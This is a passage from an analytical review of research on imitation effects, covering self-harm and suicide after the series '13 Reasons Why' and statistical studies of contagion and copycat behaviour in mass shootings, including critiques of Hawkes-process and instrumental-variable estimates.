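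In the other American analysis, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues instead found the larger increase among girls. They estimated that suicides from April to June rose by 12% among boys and 22% among girls, both statistically significant. Their separate results for April alone were weaker and lost significance after a standard adjustment for skewed data. Because the results depend so much on the age group, the months and the model, neither study is strong evidence of which sex the series affected more.

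There is also little sign in the deaths that people copied the method. American suicides by the method in the series were too rare to analyse, at no more than about two a month among teenagers. Most of the rise came from a more common method, which the series didn't show in the main character's death. In Ontario, Sinyor and colleagues estimated 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, an 18% rise, but found no increase in suicides by the method shown.

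#### The rise in March

Daniel Romer, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the result for boys made little sense as imitation. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he adjusted the same monthly data for the long-term trend and for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The April rise among boys remained, but there was a rise of about the same size in March, and the series was not released until the last day of that month. Romer found no significant increase over the three months after the release. Among girls there was a smaller, non-significant rise in April and none in March, which fits an effect of the series better.

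In a *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge and colleagues replied that they had modelled both trend and season, and that Romer had left season out. They noted that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March. A boy in the series also attempts suicide, so male viewers had a male character to imitate. They added, correctly, that Romer had reproduced their main finding of a significant April rise among boys.

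Romer's response, *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), cites evidence that the advertising had attracted too little attention to have such an effect. Discussion of the series on Twitter rose in April, and searches for suicide-related topics did not noticeably increase before 6 April. Bridge and colleagues used a forecasting method that assumes a trend continues in a straight line, but suicide among young men was rising faster than that. Among males aged 15 to 19, an older group, the rate rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017.

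Romer's argument about March is the stronger one. It seems unlikely that a trailer did as much harm as 13 hours of drama. If something else caused the March rise, then rises of this size can happen without the series, and the same cause may have continued into April. The 2021 meta-analysis partly dealt with the problem by reanalysing its two suicide studies with a separate term for the month of promotion. This keeps March from distorting the baseline, but it can't explain why March was high.

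Romer later re-examined the question using weekly data from 2013 to 2018. The study found that adolescent suicides regularly rise in spring and that no effect of *13 Reasons Why* remained after allowing for this, according to *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, a summary from Romer's own institution, the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

*Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality*, which covers young Americans from 2016 to 2021, confirms the spring rise, with rates 15% higher in April than in January. But season is only a partial answer, because both earlier American teams had included it in their models, and Romer's 2020 response had reported no seasonal cycle in the monthly data. The disagreement is about how far the spring of 2017 exceeded a normal spring at a time when youth suicide was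 already climbing, and the death counts don't settle it.

### Hospital visits for self-harm

Far more teenagers go to hospital after harming themselves than die by suicide, so studies are more likely to detect an effect in hospital records than in death records. Hospital records are also especially useful for studying girls, who attempt suicide more often than boys but die by it less often.

*13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm* (Felton, 2023) is the best study of these records. It uses a national sample of American emergency departments to estimate monthly visits for self-harm by girls aged 10 to 19 from 2006, and forecasts how many there would have been in April 2017 without the series. There were 1,297 more visits than forecast, a rise of 14% (6.5% to 23%). Visits were also high in May but close to the forecast in June and July, so the rise coincided with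 the period when people were discussing the series online. There was no comparable rise among boys or adults aged 40 to 65.

The March problem is smaller here. Felton repeated the forecast with six different cut-off months, from October 2016 to March 2017, and April and May were well above the forecast every time.

Felton also tested the method by pretending that the series had come out in each of 61 earlier months. If the 95% intervals were right, about three of these months should have shown an effect by chance. Seven did, including the month when Robin Williams died. So the intervals are somewhat too narrow, but none of the 61 estimates was as large as the one for April 2017.

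Injuries of the kind shown in the series also made up an unusually large share of girls' self-harm visits in April 2017, the eighth highest in 144 months. The share in May ranked 21st. The sample of hospitals changes every year, which makes these shares fluctuate, but those changes would not easily explain why total visits rose for girls in April and May and then returned to normal.

Results from other hospital studies are broadly consistent for girls, but not for boys. Guinovart and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Le and colleagues that used the same national emergency sample for ages 6 to 17 and found increases among both boys and girls. But it found a rise in hospital admissions only among girls.

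In Ontario, Sinyor and colleagues (2022) found 6.4% more emergency visits for self-harm than forecast, mostly among teenagers and female patients. They also made a simpler comparison with the previous year, which can easily mislead. By that measure, visits rose by 25% among teenagers, but also by 21% among people aged 30 to 45, who showed no excess over the forecast. Most of the apparent teenage rise was evidently part of a wider trend.

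### What viewers reported

Researchers who survey viewers know who watched the series, unlike researchers who study whole populations, but they seldom know what the viewers would have been like if they had not watched it.

In the most useful survey, Arendt, Romer and colleagues questioned 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 shortly before the second season of *13 Reasons Why* was released in 2018, and again a month after its release. People who stopped watching partway through had a higher risk of suicide at the second interview, while those who finished the season had a lower risk and were more willing to help someone in crisis. Romer takes this as a sign that the series harmed some viewers and helped others, so a national count of suicides shows only the net effect.

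That may be right, but whether a person finishes a distressing series partly depends on how they already feel. People whose mood is getting worse for other reasons may switch off, which would make stopping look harmful in the survey. The detailed results are also more mixed than the summary. According to Guinovart and colleagues, self-harm and suicidal thoughts fell among students who watched every episode but rose among non-students who watched any of the series.

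Other surveys had mixed results. Of the young people in one psychiatric emergency department who had seen the series, 51% believed it had increased their suicide risk. Zimerman and colleagues used Facebook to recruit 21,062 viewers who had finished the first season. Among those with earlier suicidal thoughts, 59% said they had fewer after watching and 17% said they had more. People who choose to finish a series and then answer a survey about it are likely to be those who coped best with it. Three of the more favourable papers came from a research group with indirect funding from Netflix.

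The evidence on help-seeking is also ambiguous. Conversations on Crisis Text Line, an American support service, fell by 12.7% in the 18 days after the first season of *13 Reasons Why* came out, while online searches for suicide hotlines and prevention increased. The drop might mean that fewer people were in distress, or that a story in which seeking help fails had discouraged some people from trying.

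### One series and fiction in general

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson has argued for years that fiction does not cause suicides. His meta-analysis, *13 Reasons Why Not* (2019), combined population studies with smaller surveys and experiments. *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors*, by VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen, quotes its statement that the evidence "is not able to support the contention" that fictional suicides lead to contagion in viewers, but describes the evidence on media portrayals as mixed.

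The 2021 meta-analysis criticises Ferguson's for pooling very different study designs and outcomes (from suicides to symptoms of depression), leaving out several key studies, and not assessing quality in a structured way. These are serious faults. A laboratory study of mood after a film and a count of national deaths measure different things, so their average has no clear meaning. Ferguson's review had also appeared by November 2018, before either American study of deaths after *13 Reasons Why*.

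Small surveys can also miss rare effects, which matters for attacks as well. Ferguson's later survey of 174 young people and their caregivers found no association between watching fiction about suicide and having suicidal thoughts. But the United States has roughly 20 million girls aged 10 to 19, so Felton's 1,297 extra hospital visits come to about one for every 16,000 of them. A survey of 174 people could not detect an effect that rare, even if it was real and caused great harm.

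Ferguson's warning against general claims is better supported. Most of the older studies found no clear rise in suicides, and the better evidence on deaths comes from a single series. The 2021 paper's conclusion that portrayals in entertainment "may increase" suicides is fair only with the emphasis on "may". Its data do not show that fiction about suicide generally raises the suicide rate by 18%, and its authors suspect that stories with different messages have different effects.

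The evidence suggests that the first season of *13 Reasons Why* probably led some teenage girls to harm themselves. It is much less clear whether the series increased deaths. The rise in hospital visits did not depend on a famous or admired victim, since the character is bullied at school and the actress was little known before the series. Like the case of Alfred Redl, this weakens the idea that only the deaths of beloved people are imitated.

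All these population estimates measure the effect of releasing the series, including the publicity, the arguments online and the effect of one friend's self-harm on another. A teenager could therefore have been affected without watching the series. No population study compared versions of the season with and without the graphic scene, so nobody knows how much of the harm came from that scene rather than the plot or the publicity. A developer would need to know this to decide whether to refuse a single generated picture.

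## Whether mass shootings become more likely after earlier ones

Mass shootings are too rare for researchers to compare a month's deaths with a forecast, as they can with suicide, so most researchers have looked at the dates of shootings instead. If one shooting makes another more likely, shootings should cluster more than they would by chance. A few studies also measure news coverage to test whether shootings become more frequent after heavier coverage.

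Nearly all of this research is American, and its results depend on what counts as a mass shooting. In *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (2021), the criminologist James Alan Fox compares eight databases. The Gun Violence Archive includes any incident with at least four people shot, and lists 2,957 of them from 2013 to 2020. Fox's database lists only 165 from 1976 to 2020, because it is limited to public shootings that killed at least four victims and had no link to another crime such as robbery. Below, "mass killing" means an incident with at least four deaths, not counting the attacker's, and "public mass shooting" means a shooting that meets Fox's definition.

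### The self-exciting model

In a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Towers and colleagues were the first to apply one to mass killings and school shootings, and wrote the expected number of events on day t as

expected events = N₀(t) + N_secondary × Σ P(t − tᵢ)

N₀(t) is the baseline, the number of events expected that day if no event ever influenced another. The sum runs over all earlier events, with tᵢ as the day of event i, and P spreads each event's influence over the days that follow:

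P(k) = e^(−(k−1)/T) − e^(−k/T)

Here k is the number of days since the event and T is the average delay before a follow-on event. The values of P add up to 1, so N_secondary is the total number of further events that one event directly sets off.

For mass killings with firearms, the best fit was N_secondary = 0.30 and T = 13.2 days, which means that in the model each killing leads to an average of 0.30 more, after an average delay of 13.2 days. On the day after a killing, P(1) = 1 − e^(−1/13.2) = 0.073, so the killing adds 0.30 × 0.073 = 0.022 expected killings. An average day has 0.060 (176 killings in eight years), so the risk rises by more than a third. (The paper gives the rate of mass killings with firearms as one every 12.5 days, or 0.08 a day, but that is the rate for all 232 mass killings in the data, with or without firearms.) Two weeks after the killing, the increase has fallen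 to 0.008. In the model, 37% of follow-on killings come later than the 13.2-day average.

Follow-on killings can set off others, so a single killing leads to about 0.43 more on average (0.30 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on). If the model is right, roughly 30% of these killings would not have happened when they did without an earlier one.

| Events | Number | Follow-on events per event (95% interval) | Average delay in days (95% interval) | p |
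|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass killings, 2006–2013 | 232 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.56) | 13.3 (4.6 to 58.6) | 0.004 |
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) | 0.037 |
| School shootings, 1998–2013 | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) | under 0.001 |
| Mass shootings with at most three deaths, 2005–2013 | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) | 0.18 |

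The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no contagion. Most of the p-values are small, but the intervals are wide. The data are consistent with anything from one follow-on killing for every eight killings with firearms to more than one for every two. The delay could be anywhere from four days to almost seven weeks.

Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion in the last group, and suggest that these less deadly shootings are so common that they cause less of a sensation. But the estimate for that group, 0.28, is almost the same as the estimates for mass killings, though its interval extends lower. The table gives no real reason to think that deadlier events are more contagious.

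The dates alone can't show why events cluster. Towers and colleagues let the baseline follow a running average of the data, which accounts for slow changes over the years. But if something other than contagion raised the rate of killings for a few weeks, the model would count that cluster as contagion. They also tested for clustering in space and found that events close together in time were no closer together geographically. This fits an influence that reaches the whole country, such as television news, but it fits any other national influence equally well. They acknowledge that they tested for contagion "by whatever means", and that gaps or biases in the privately compiled lists might have produced the pattern.

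### Attempts to repeat the result

Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, compared the dates of the same 232 killings with 500 simulations with random dates. They found no sign of short-term contagion, but thought copycat effects might exist over longer periods.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that Lankford and Tomek's test could hardly have detected contagion. The test counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Random dates would put about 69% of killings in that window, and the contagion model predicts 71%. The figures are close because the model predicts extra killings in the first few days and a shortage from about a week onwards, which nearly cancel out by day 14. The observed figure was 71%, but 232 killings are too few to distinguish 69% from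 71%.

The reply also used the Akaike information criterion to compare how well the two models fit the full pattern of gaps between killings. This score rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. The contagion model scored 260.8 and the random model 272.3, a clear difference by the usual standards. On 102 later killings, from 2014 to October 2017, they scored 313.3 and 324.9 respectively.

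A test on new data is valuable, and few studies of imitation include one. But some of the contagion model's advantage may come from its baseline, which could vary over time and allowed for mass killings being more common on Saturdays, while the random model assumed the same rate every day. In the new data, only 62% of killings came within 14 days of the previous one, fewer than either model predicted, so the case for contagion there depends on an excess in the first few days. The reply doesn't address Lankford and Tomek's comparison of killings that received different levels of public attention, which also showed no contagion.

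*Random Acts of Violence?* (King and Jacobson, 2017) studied 323 mass killings from January 2006 to October 2016. The timing looked random within each type, such as family killings or public killings, but not when all the types were pooled. This is only partly a failed replication, though researchers often cite it as one. If each type happened at random and independently of the others, the pooled dates would be random too. So either the types influence each other, which seems unlikely for a family killing and a robbery, or their rates rise and fall together for some other reason, or the separate groups were too small to reveal the clustering within them.

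Boyd and Molyneux dropped the assumption that contagion fades along a smooth exponential curve, and estimated its shape directly from four American databases.

| Database | Events | Follow-on events per event | Share of these within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

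These estimates are much higher than those of Towers and colleagues, probably because Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant baseline. When the rate of shootings rises for any reason, a model with a constant baseline can only account for the additional shootings as a result of earlier ones. In the Mother Jones data, 40% of events fell in the last five of 21 years. Boyd and Molyneux say that a baseline that changes over time might suit these data better. The timing also varies so much between databases that it is hard to believe all four describe the same process.

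Their model allowed deadlier shootings to set off more events, so it provides a rough test of dose-response. If coverage spreads contagion, the shootings with the most victims should set off the most events, because they get the most coverage. In all four databases, the group of shootings with the most victims set off fewer events than the group with the fewest. In the Stanford data, the multiplier fell from 0.92 for the smallest shootings to 0.13 for the largest. These figures have large errors, so they are weak evidence against a media effect, but they don't support one.

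### Attackers who die and attackers who survive

In *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, Diouane and Silver (2026) divided 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 into those where the attacker died at the scene (128) and those where the attacker survived (72). Their model, a bivariate Hawkes process, allows a shooting of either kind to raise the chance of later shootings of both kinds.

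In the largest effect, each shooting with a surviving attacker set off an estimated 0.34 shootings in which the attacker died (0.09 to 0.81), after an average of 20 days. The effect in the other direction was only 0.02. Diouane and Silver suggest that surviving attackers stay in the news through investigations and trials, and that imitators want the notoriety without the trial. Fox's research gives this some support, as he found that shootings that end in an arrest get more coverage than those in which the attacker dies.

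The statistics are too weak to support much of this. Diouane and Silver assumed that every effect lies between 0 and 1, so none of their intervals can include zero, and an interval that begins at 0.09 is weaker evidence than it looks. They also used a constant baseline, but shootings in which the attacker died rose from about 1.2 a year before 2000 to 3.5 a year afterwards. Their check showed that the model did not fit these shootings over the whole period. When they split the data at 2000, the average delay in the later period fell from 20 days to about four.

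The paper's separate estimates for before and after 2000 also seem to contain a mistake. The paper gives the baseline for shootings in which the attacker died as 0.009 a day before 2000 and 0.003 a day after. But only 41 of these shootings happened before 2000, or about 0.003 a day in total, and the baseline can't exceed the total. The two figures look swapped. If the other estimates are swapped too, the paper's finding that this effect grew stronger after 2000 is reversed.

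Diouane and Silver say they are studying only an attacker's decision to die, which can take seconds, and not whether one attack leads to another, because an attack takes a lot of planning. But their model counts the whole second attack, not just the decision to die, as a result of the first. To study the decision alone, they would have to take the attacks as given and test whether the outcomes of earlier attacks predict how each one ends.

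Their point about planning does matter for every study of short-term contagion. Someone who attacks within two weeks of another shooting had probably started preparing before it. The earlier shooting may have led them to attack sooner, or it may have persuaded them to carry out an attack they would otherwise have abandoned. Only the second effect increases the number of attacks, but the self-exciting models count both as contagion.

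According to Diouane and Silver, *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect. This fairly describes the research on the timing of mass killings as a whole.

### Adding the news coverage

If news coverage makes further attacks more likely, an attack that nobody outside the area hears about can't have that effect. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, notes that most mass shootings get little or no national coverage. Fox objects that Towers and colleagues treated all mass killings by gunfire as if they had received a lot of coverage. By his count, nearly half are family killings, almost 20% are for profit, and only 23% are public shootings unconnected with profit.

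Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, therefore measured the coverage from 2000 to 2018 in 16 major daily newspapers, the Associated Press national wire and network television news. Their model is also self-exciting, but it treats both shootings and news reports as events, so it can estimate the effect of each on the other.

Newspaper coverage of mass shootings did not rise in the month before a public mass shooting. It peaked shortly afterwards and faded over about two weeks. Wire and television coverage followed the same pattern more quickly. In Fox and colleagues' model, public mass shootings strongly affected coverage, but coverage had little effect on later shootings, at least in the short term. They also found no strong tendency for shootings to set off others directly. Family killings and other non-public shootings had no appreciable connection with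 coverage in either direction.

This is the best study of timing because it measures news coverage, which is supposed to spread the contagion, and concentrates on the shootings that receive it. It doesn't cover social media, and Fox says it doesn't rule out imitation after several years.

*What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* (Lin, Fei and colleagues, 2018) is not evidence of contagion. The researchers found that the more online coverage there was per day after a shooting, the sooner the next shooting came, with a very strong correlation of −0.70. But they calculated coverage per day by dividing the number of articles by the number of days until the next shooting. If 1,000 articles follow a shooting, coverage is 100 articles a day when the next shooting comes after 10 days, and 10 a day when it comes after 100. The correlation would therefore appear even if coverage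 had no effect, especially since most articles come out in the first two weeks.

### When a disaster pushes shootings off the news

Even a careful study of timing can mislead, because whatever influences how much editors report may also influence shooters. Political tension might crowd shootings out of the news while making them more likely, which would hide a real effect of coverage. A quiet summer might leave more room for reports about shootings while something else raises the number of them, which could make coverage look more influential than it is.

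One way around this problem is to use an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changes exposure but should affect the outcome in no other way. *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (Jetter and Walker, 2018) uses deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfires around the world. When many people die in a distant heatwave, the news has less time for shootings, but the heatwave presumably has no other effect on a potential attacker in Ohio. So if there are fewer shootings in the week after such a disaster, the likely reason is the reduced coverage.

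On average, 3.7% of *ABC World News Tonight*, the most watched American evening news programme, went to items with "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline. The study's data on shootings came from the Gun Violence Archive, which had 912 incidents between January 2013 and June 2016.

Each unit on the study's scale of disaster deaths reduced the share of news about shootings by 0.133 percentage points. The results imply that the same unit also reduced the number of shootings over the next seven days by 0.110. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.83 extra shootings for each percentage point of coverage. At the average level of coverage, this comes to about three shootings a week, or 55% of all the mass shootings in the data.

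Jetter and Walker revised their study in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), using a different instrument and different data, which cover mass shootings from 2006 to 2017. The disasters it uses are now 132 earthquakes, 10 epidemics and 16 periods of volcanic activity in countries with many American emigrants. An increase of one standard deviation in shooting news raised the number of mass shootings by about 73% of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted three to four weeks.

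These two papers come closest to testing whether attacks increase with the amount of news coverage. They are also the main evidence that coverage causes shootings in the short term, so the case for that effect depends largely on whether their method works.

#### Whether the assumption holds

Jetter and Walker made several sensible checks in the 2018 version. Shootings were no less common on days with many disaster deaths, so attackers did not seem to avoid those days. Coverage did not "predict" earlier shootings, which it could not have caused. The result also held when they left out disasters in the United States, where extreme weather could prevent shootings directly by keeping people at home.

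These checks make the assumption more plausible, but no check can prove it. A big disaster displaces all kinds of news, including reports on politics and other crimes. If any of that news affects potential attackers, the method attributes the effect to shooting coverage. Small errors also grow because disasters change shooting coverage only slightly. Dividing by 0.133 multiplies any direct effect of disasters on shootings by 7.5.

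The instrument also depends heavily on a few days. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of strength, should be at least 10, but it was 14.0 with all the data and 8.2 without the four days with the most disaster deaths. The 2022 instrument has a different problem. Its 158 disasters cover 950 days, and the ten epidemics probably account for many of those days, since an earthquake is over in minutes. Months with an epidemic may differ from other months in ways unrelated to the evening news.

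#### Whether the numbers are believable

The best reason to doubt the estimates is their size. The 2018 estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 1.34, which implies that average coverage explains between 21% and 89% of mass shootings. When Jetter and Walker counted deaths instead of incidents, the share attributed to coverage was 96%. But the Gun Violence Archive includes many shootings that have little to do with the evening news. Fox found that nearly half of its incidents killed nobody and only 7% killed four or more. Average coverage takes up 3.7% of a half-hour programme, or about one minute a night, and it is hard to see how that could cause most of these shootings.

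The 2022 estimate has the same problem. *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* reports 490 news segments, 274 mass shootings, and a standard deviation of 0.389 for shooting news. An average week had 0.44 shootings, with a standard deviation of about 0.66 if they happened at random. If the 0.389 is in segments a day and the outcome is the number of shootings over the following week, as in the 2018 version, an extra 0.389 segments would add 0.73 standard deviations, or about 0.48 shootings. That more than doubles the weekly average. If all 490 segments had this effect, they would have caused about 600 mass shootings, more than the 274 that happened.

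So the estimate can't be right for coverage in general. It might hold for the segments that disasters displace from the news, which are probably follow-up reports rather than the first news of a massacre. But there is no obvious reason a follow-up report should be more dangerous than the first.

#### What kind of influence it would be

The 2022 version also examined how coverage could lead to shootings. It found that shooting news had no effect on murders in general, which suggests that the news does not just make people more violent. Mass shootings were more likely after anniversaries of the deadliest past shootings. They were about as common as usual during the Olympics and the Super Bowl, when an attacker could expect less attention. Jetter and Walker conclude that attackers copy earlier attacks rather than mainly seeking fame.

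The anniversary result fits imitation well, but imitation may affect only when an attack happens, not whether it happens. Someone who admires an earlier attacker and has already decided to attack might choose the anniversary. The Olympics result is weak evidence against fame as a motive, because attackers who want fame may not consider what else is on television when they choose a date.

Jetter (2017), in *Mediated Terrorism*, applied the same idea to American television news about Al-Qaeda and the group's attacks, again with disasters as the instrument. Jetter and Walker count this study among those in which television affected terrorism. The assumption that disasters influence attacks only through news coverage is harder to defend here, because a disaster can directly affect a group that operates in the region. Berrebi and Ostwald (2011) examined whether natural disasters themselves incite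 terrorism. An organisation can also plan its attacks around publicity, which is different from one person imitating another. The study agrees with the work on shootings, but the two share a researcher and a method, so any flaw in the method would affect both.

### Why Fox and Jetter disagree

The disagreement is partly about which shootings each study covered. Fox and colleagues found that coverage had little effect on public mass shootings and no connection with other mass shootings, which make up most of Jetter and Walker's data. Jetter and Walker's estimate is enormous, but it should be small if Fox and colleagues are right, because coverage could then affect only a minority of the shootings in that data.

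The difference in method matters more. Before they used the instrument, Jetter and Walker ran an ordinary regression of shootings on coverage and found −0.002 shootings per percentage point, with a standard error of 0.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the two teams agree that shootings don't become noticeably more common after heavy coverage, but they disagree on whether something is masking an effect.

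Jetter and Walker think so and offer two explanations. The first is that errors in measuring coverage pull the estimate from an ordinary regression towards zero. This can't explain much, because the measure would have to be nearly all noise to shrink 0.83 to almost nothing, and ABC's shooting coverage had a correlation of 0.81 with NBC's. The second is that some outside influence, such as social tension, reduces coverage and increases shootings. Police and the public may also become more alert after heavy coverage and prevent some attacks. But any such influence would have to almost exactly cancel an effect that accounts for half of all mass shootings. A flaw in the instrument seems much more likely.

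Coverage may still have an effect. A small positive effect would fit the results of Fox and colleagues, and Jetter and Walker may be right about the direction of the effect but badly wrong about its size. But neither 55% nor 73% is a sound basis for estimating how many attacks a change in coverage would prevent.

### How small an effect these studies could find

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that they want to compare the number of attacks in the years before some change with the number in an equal period after it. If attacks are independent and nothing else changes, the number of attacks they need in the first period is

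7.85 × (2 + r) / r²

where r is the rise they hope to detect, so 0.05 for 5%. The constant 7.85 comes from the 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. For a 5% rise the formula gives 6,437 attacks. At 29.2 mass killings a year, the rate that Towers and colleagues report, that takes 220 years before the change and another 220 after it.

| Rise in the rate | All mass killings (29.2 a year) | Mass killings with firearms (22 a year) | Public mass shootings (5 a year) |
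|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 220 years | 293 years | 1,287 years |
| 10% | 56 years | 75 years | 330 years |
| 30% | 7 years | 9 years | 40 years |

Each figure is the length of one of the two periods. The rate of five public mass shootings a year comes from Diouane and Silver's data, which include 123 since 2000.

Studies of clustering do better because they look for a rise concentrated in a few weeks. With 123 public mass shootings in just under 25 years, chance alone would put about 24 pairs within two weeks of each other, give or take about five. If each shooting set off 0.30 others on average, with the delay that Towers and colleagues estimated, there would be another 24 pairs, which would be hard to miss. This is a good reason to accept Fox and colleagues' conclusion that there is no strong contagion among public mass shootings. But if each shooting set off only 0.05 others, there would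 be about four extra pairs, which no study of these data could distinguish from chance.

A null result therefore rules out only large effects, but small ones matter too. A 5% rise in mass killings with firearms would mean about one more each year, and by Fox's figures these killings have more than five victims on average.

The same arithmetic limits what researchers could learn from changing a generator's rules. A new refusal policy would alter what potential attackers see much less than a change in national news coverage would. Even if the policy reduced mass killings by several percent, which would be a large effect for such a policy, researchers could not detect the reduction from the number of attacks within the lifetime of anyone who worked on it.

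## Attackers who studied earlier attackers

To find out whether one attacker copied another, researchers study what attackers wrote, said and kept on their computers, because the dates of attacks can't show this. The criminologists Adam Lankford and Jason Silva published the largest study of this kind in 2024. (Lankford also co-wrote the paper that found no short-term contagion in American mass killings.) Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*, reports that they collected 205 documented cases of shooters influenced by an earlier attacker.

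The cases come from public shootings worldwide from 1966 to 2022, excluding gang and domestic violence. A shooter counted as a copycat only if a manifesto, a social media post or an investigation showed a clear connection to a role model. Because this rule required evidence of a link, Lankford and Silva could test separately whether copycats resemble their role models. They ran 2,000 simulations matching the copycats with random attackers from a set of 857.

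Of the copycats, 98% were the same sex as their role model, 68% were the same race, and 59% attacked in the same country. The most common age gap between the two was zero. Copycats were nearly three times as likely as chance would predict to attack the same type of place, such as a school or a place of worship. Their attacks were also 39% more likely to end the same way, whether in suicide, death at the hands of police or arrest.

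Some of these figures could be high even without imitation. If 95% of attackers are men, two attackers picked at random will be the same sex about 90% of the time. Age probably explains part of the match in location, because teenage attackers tend to target schools whoever their role model is. People also choose role models who resemble them. The similarities are good evidence that copycats identify with earlier attackers, but weaker evidence that the earlier attackers changed what the copycats did.

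On average, copycats killed 10 fewer people than their role models and injured 15 fewer. Dolan mentions the idea that an act loses force each time someone copies it. A simpler explanation is that attackers become role models partly because they killed unusually many people, so most later attackers would kill fewer anyway.

### Eight years later

On average, copycats attacked nearly eight years after their role models, and almost 80% attacked more than a year later. A study that looks for extra attacks in the weeks after an attack would miss nearly all of these copycats. So Fox and colleagues can be right that coverage has little short-term effect on public mass shootings, even though many attackers study their predecessors.

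The delay is measured from the role model's attack, but the copycat may have learned of it much later. If a 16-year-old first read about a 1999 massacre in 2022 and attacked a month afterwards, the delay would be recorded as 23 years. The long delays therefore show that an old attack can still attract imitators, including people who were not born when it happened, but not that exposure works slowly. Some of these imitators could first learn of the attack from a generated depiction.

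De Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil (2025), in *Tiroteos en masa y efecto imitador*, searched public records on 178 mass shootings outside the United States from 1999 to 2022. They looked for attackers who had studied earlier shootings while planning their own, or whose writings showed the influence of earlier shootings. They found 21 such attackers in nine countries. All were male and under 35, and 14 attacked schools or colleges.

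Seventeen of the 21 attackers drew on the 1999 attack at Columbine High School in Colorado, in which two students killed 13 people and then themselves. Only one of the 21 attacked within two years of Columbine. Columbine influenced more of them than any other attack did, partly because the study begins with Columbine, so every attacker in it could have copied that attack. The 2011 attacks in Norway influenced five of the 21, but eight had already attacked by then, so the share was five of the 13 who could have copied the Norwegian attacker.

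De Andrade Melo and colleagues identified copycats in about 12% of the 178 mass shootings they studied. The true share could well be higher, since many attackers leave no record of what influenced them. They also report that copycats committed at least half of the mass shootings in seven of nine countries, but this exaggerates how common copycats are, because the nine are only the countries where they found a copycat and had just 48 of the 178 shootings. Silva worked on both studies and they cover many of the same years, so the 21 cases do not independently confirm the 205.

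### A chain that begins in Pittsburgh

In October 2018 a gunman killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. About a minute before the attack, he posted a short message on a social network. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) traced later attackers' references to him and to that message.

| Later attack | Time since Pittsburgh | Link to the Pittsburgh attacker |
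|---|---|---|
| Mosques in Christchurch, March 2019 | Under 5 months | Used words from the last message to name a profile picture |
| Synagogue in Poway, California, April 2019 | 6 months | Named him five times in a manifesto |
| Supermarket in Buffalo, May 2022 | 3½ years | Named him in a manifesto and a log, and on a weapon |
| Bar in Bratislava, October 2022 | 4 years | Listed him as a role model two days before |
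| Shop in Jacksonville, August 2023 | Nearly 5 years | Wrote words on a weapon that probably refer to the last message |
| School in Nashville, January 2025 | Over 6 years | Named him three times in an online log |
| School in Minneapolis, August 2025 | Nearly 7 years | Wrote his name on a weapon, along with the same words as the Jacksonville attacker |

This is firm evidence that attackers on three continents knew of the Pittsburgh attacker, and that most of them admired him. It is much weaker evidence that they would not have attacked without him, because several of them honoured a series of attackers and would still have had the others to admire if the Pittsburgh attack had never happened. The Nashville attacker, for example, listed four "heroes".

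The Pittsburgh attacker had himself studied the 2011 attacks in Norway. But his motive seems to have come mainly from a conspiracy theory that Jews are replacing white people with immigrants. He heard it on talk radio in 2016 or 2017 and was sceptical at first. By April 2018, after following the news and doing his own research online, he believed it, and he began planning an attack.

Amman and colleagues argue that attackers take tactical advice from their predecessors as well as inspiration. Most of what they report about the seven later attackers is names, praise and slogans, which doesn't show that those attackers took tactical advice. They have better evidence about the Pittsburgh attacker, who criticised the mistakes of earlier attackers and said he had prepared differently because of one of them.

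Attackers in this chain also thought about how others would portray them. The Pittsburgh attacker delayed his attack by a week because he expected children to be there and thought killing them would not win people to his cause. In his manifesto, the Poway attacker asked readers to spread it and make memes. An admirer who makes a heroic picture of such an attacker does roughly what the attacker hoped for.

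Some admirers of earlier attackers organised through Terrorgram, a loose network of channels on the messaging service Telegram that encouraged attacks to hasten the collapse of society. Its members published a calendar of "saints" with the date and death toll of each attack, and in 2022 they released a documentary celebrating 106 attackers. At the request of Amman and colleagues, the German research centre CeMAS searched more than 300 Terrorgram channels for the Pittsburgh attacker's full name. It found 116 original messages and 420 forwards in the network's channels and discussion groups, and the number of mentions rose every October, the month of the attack.

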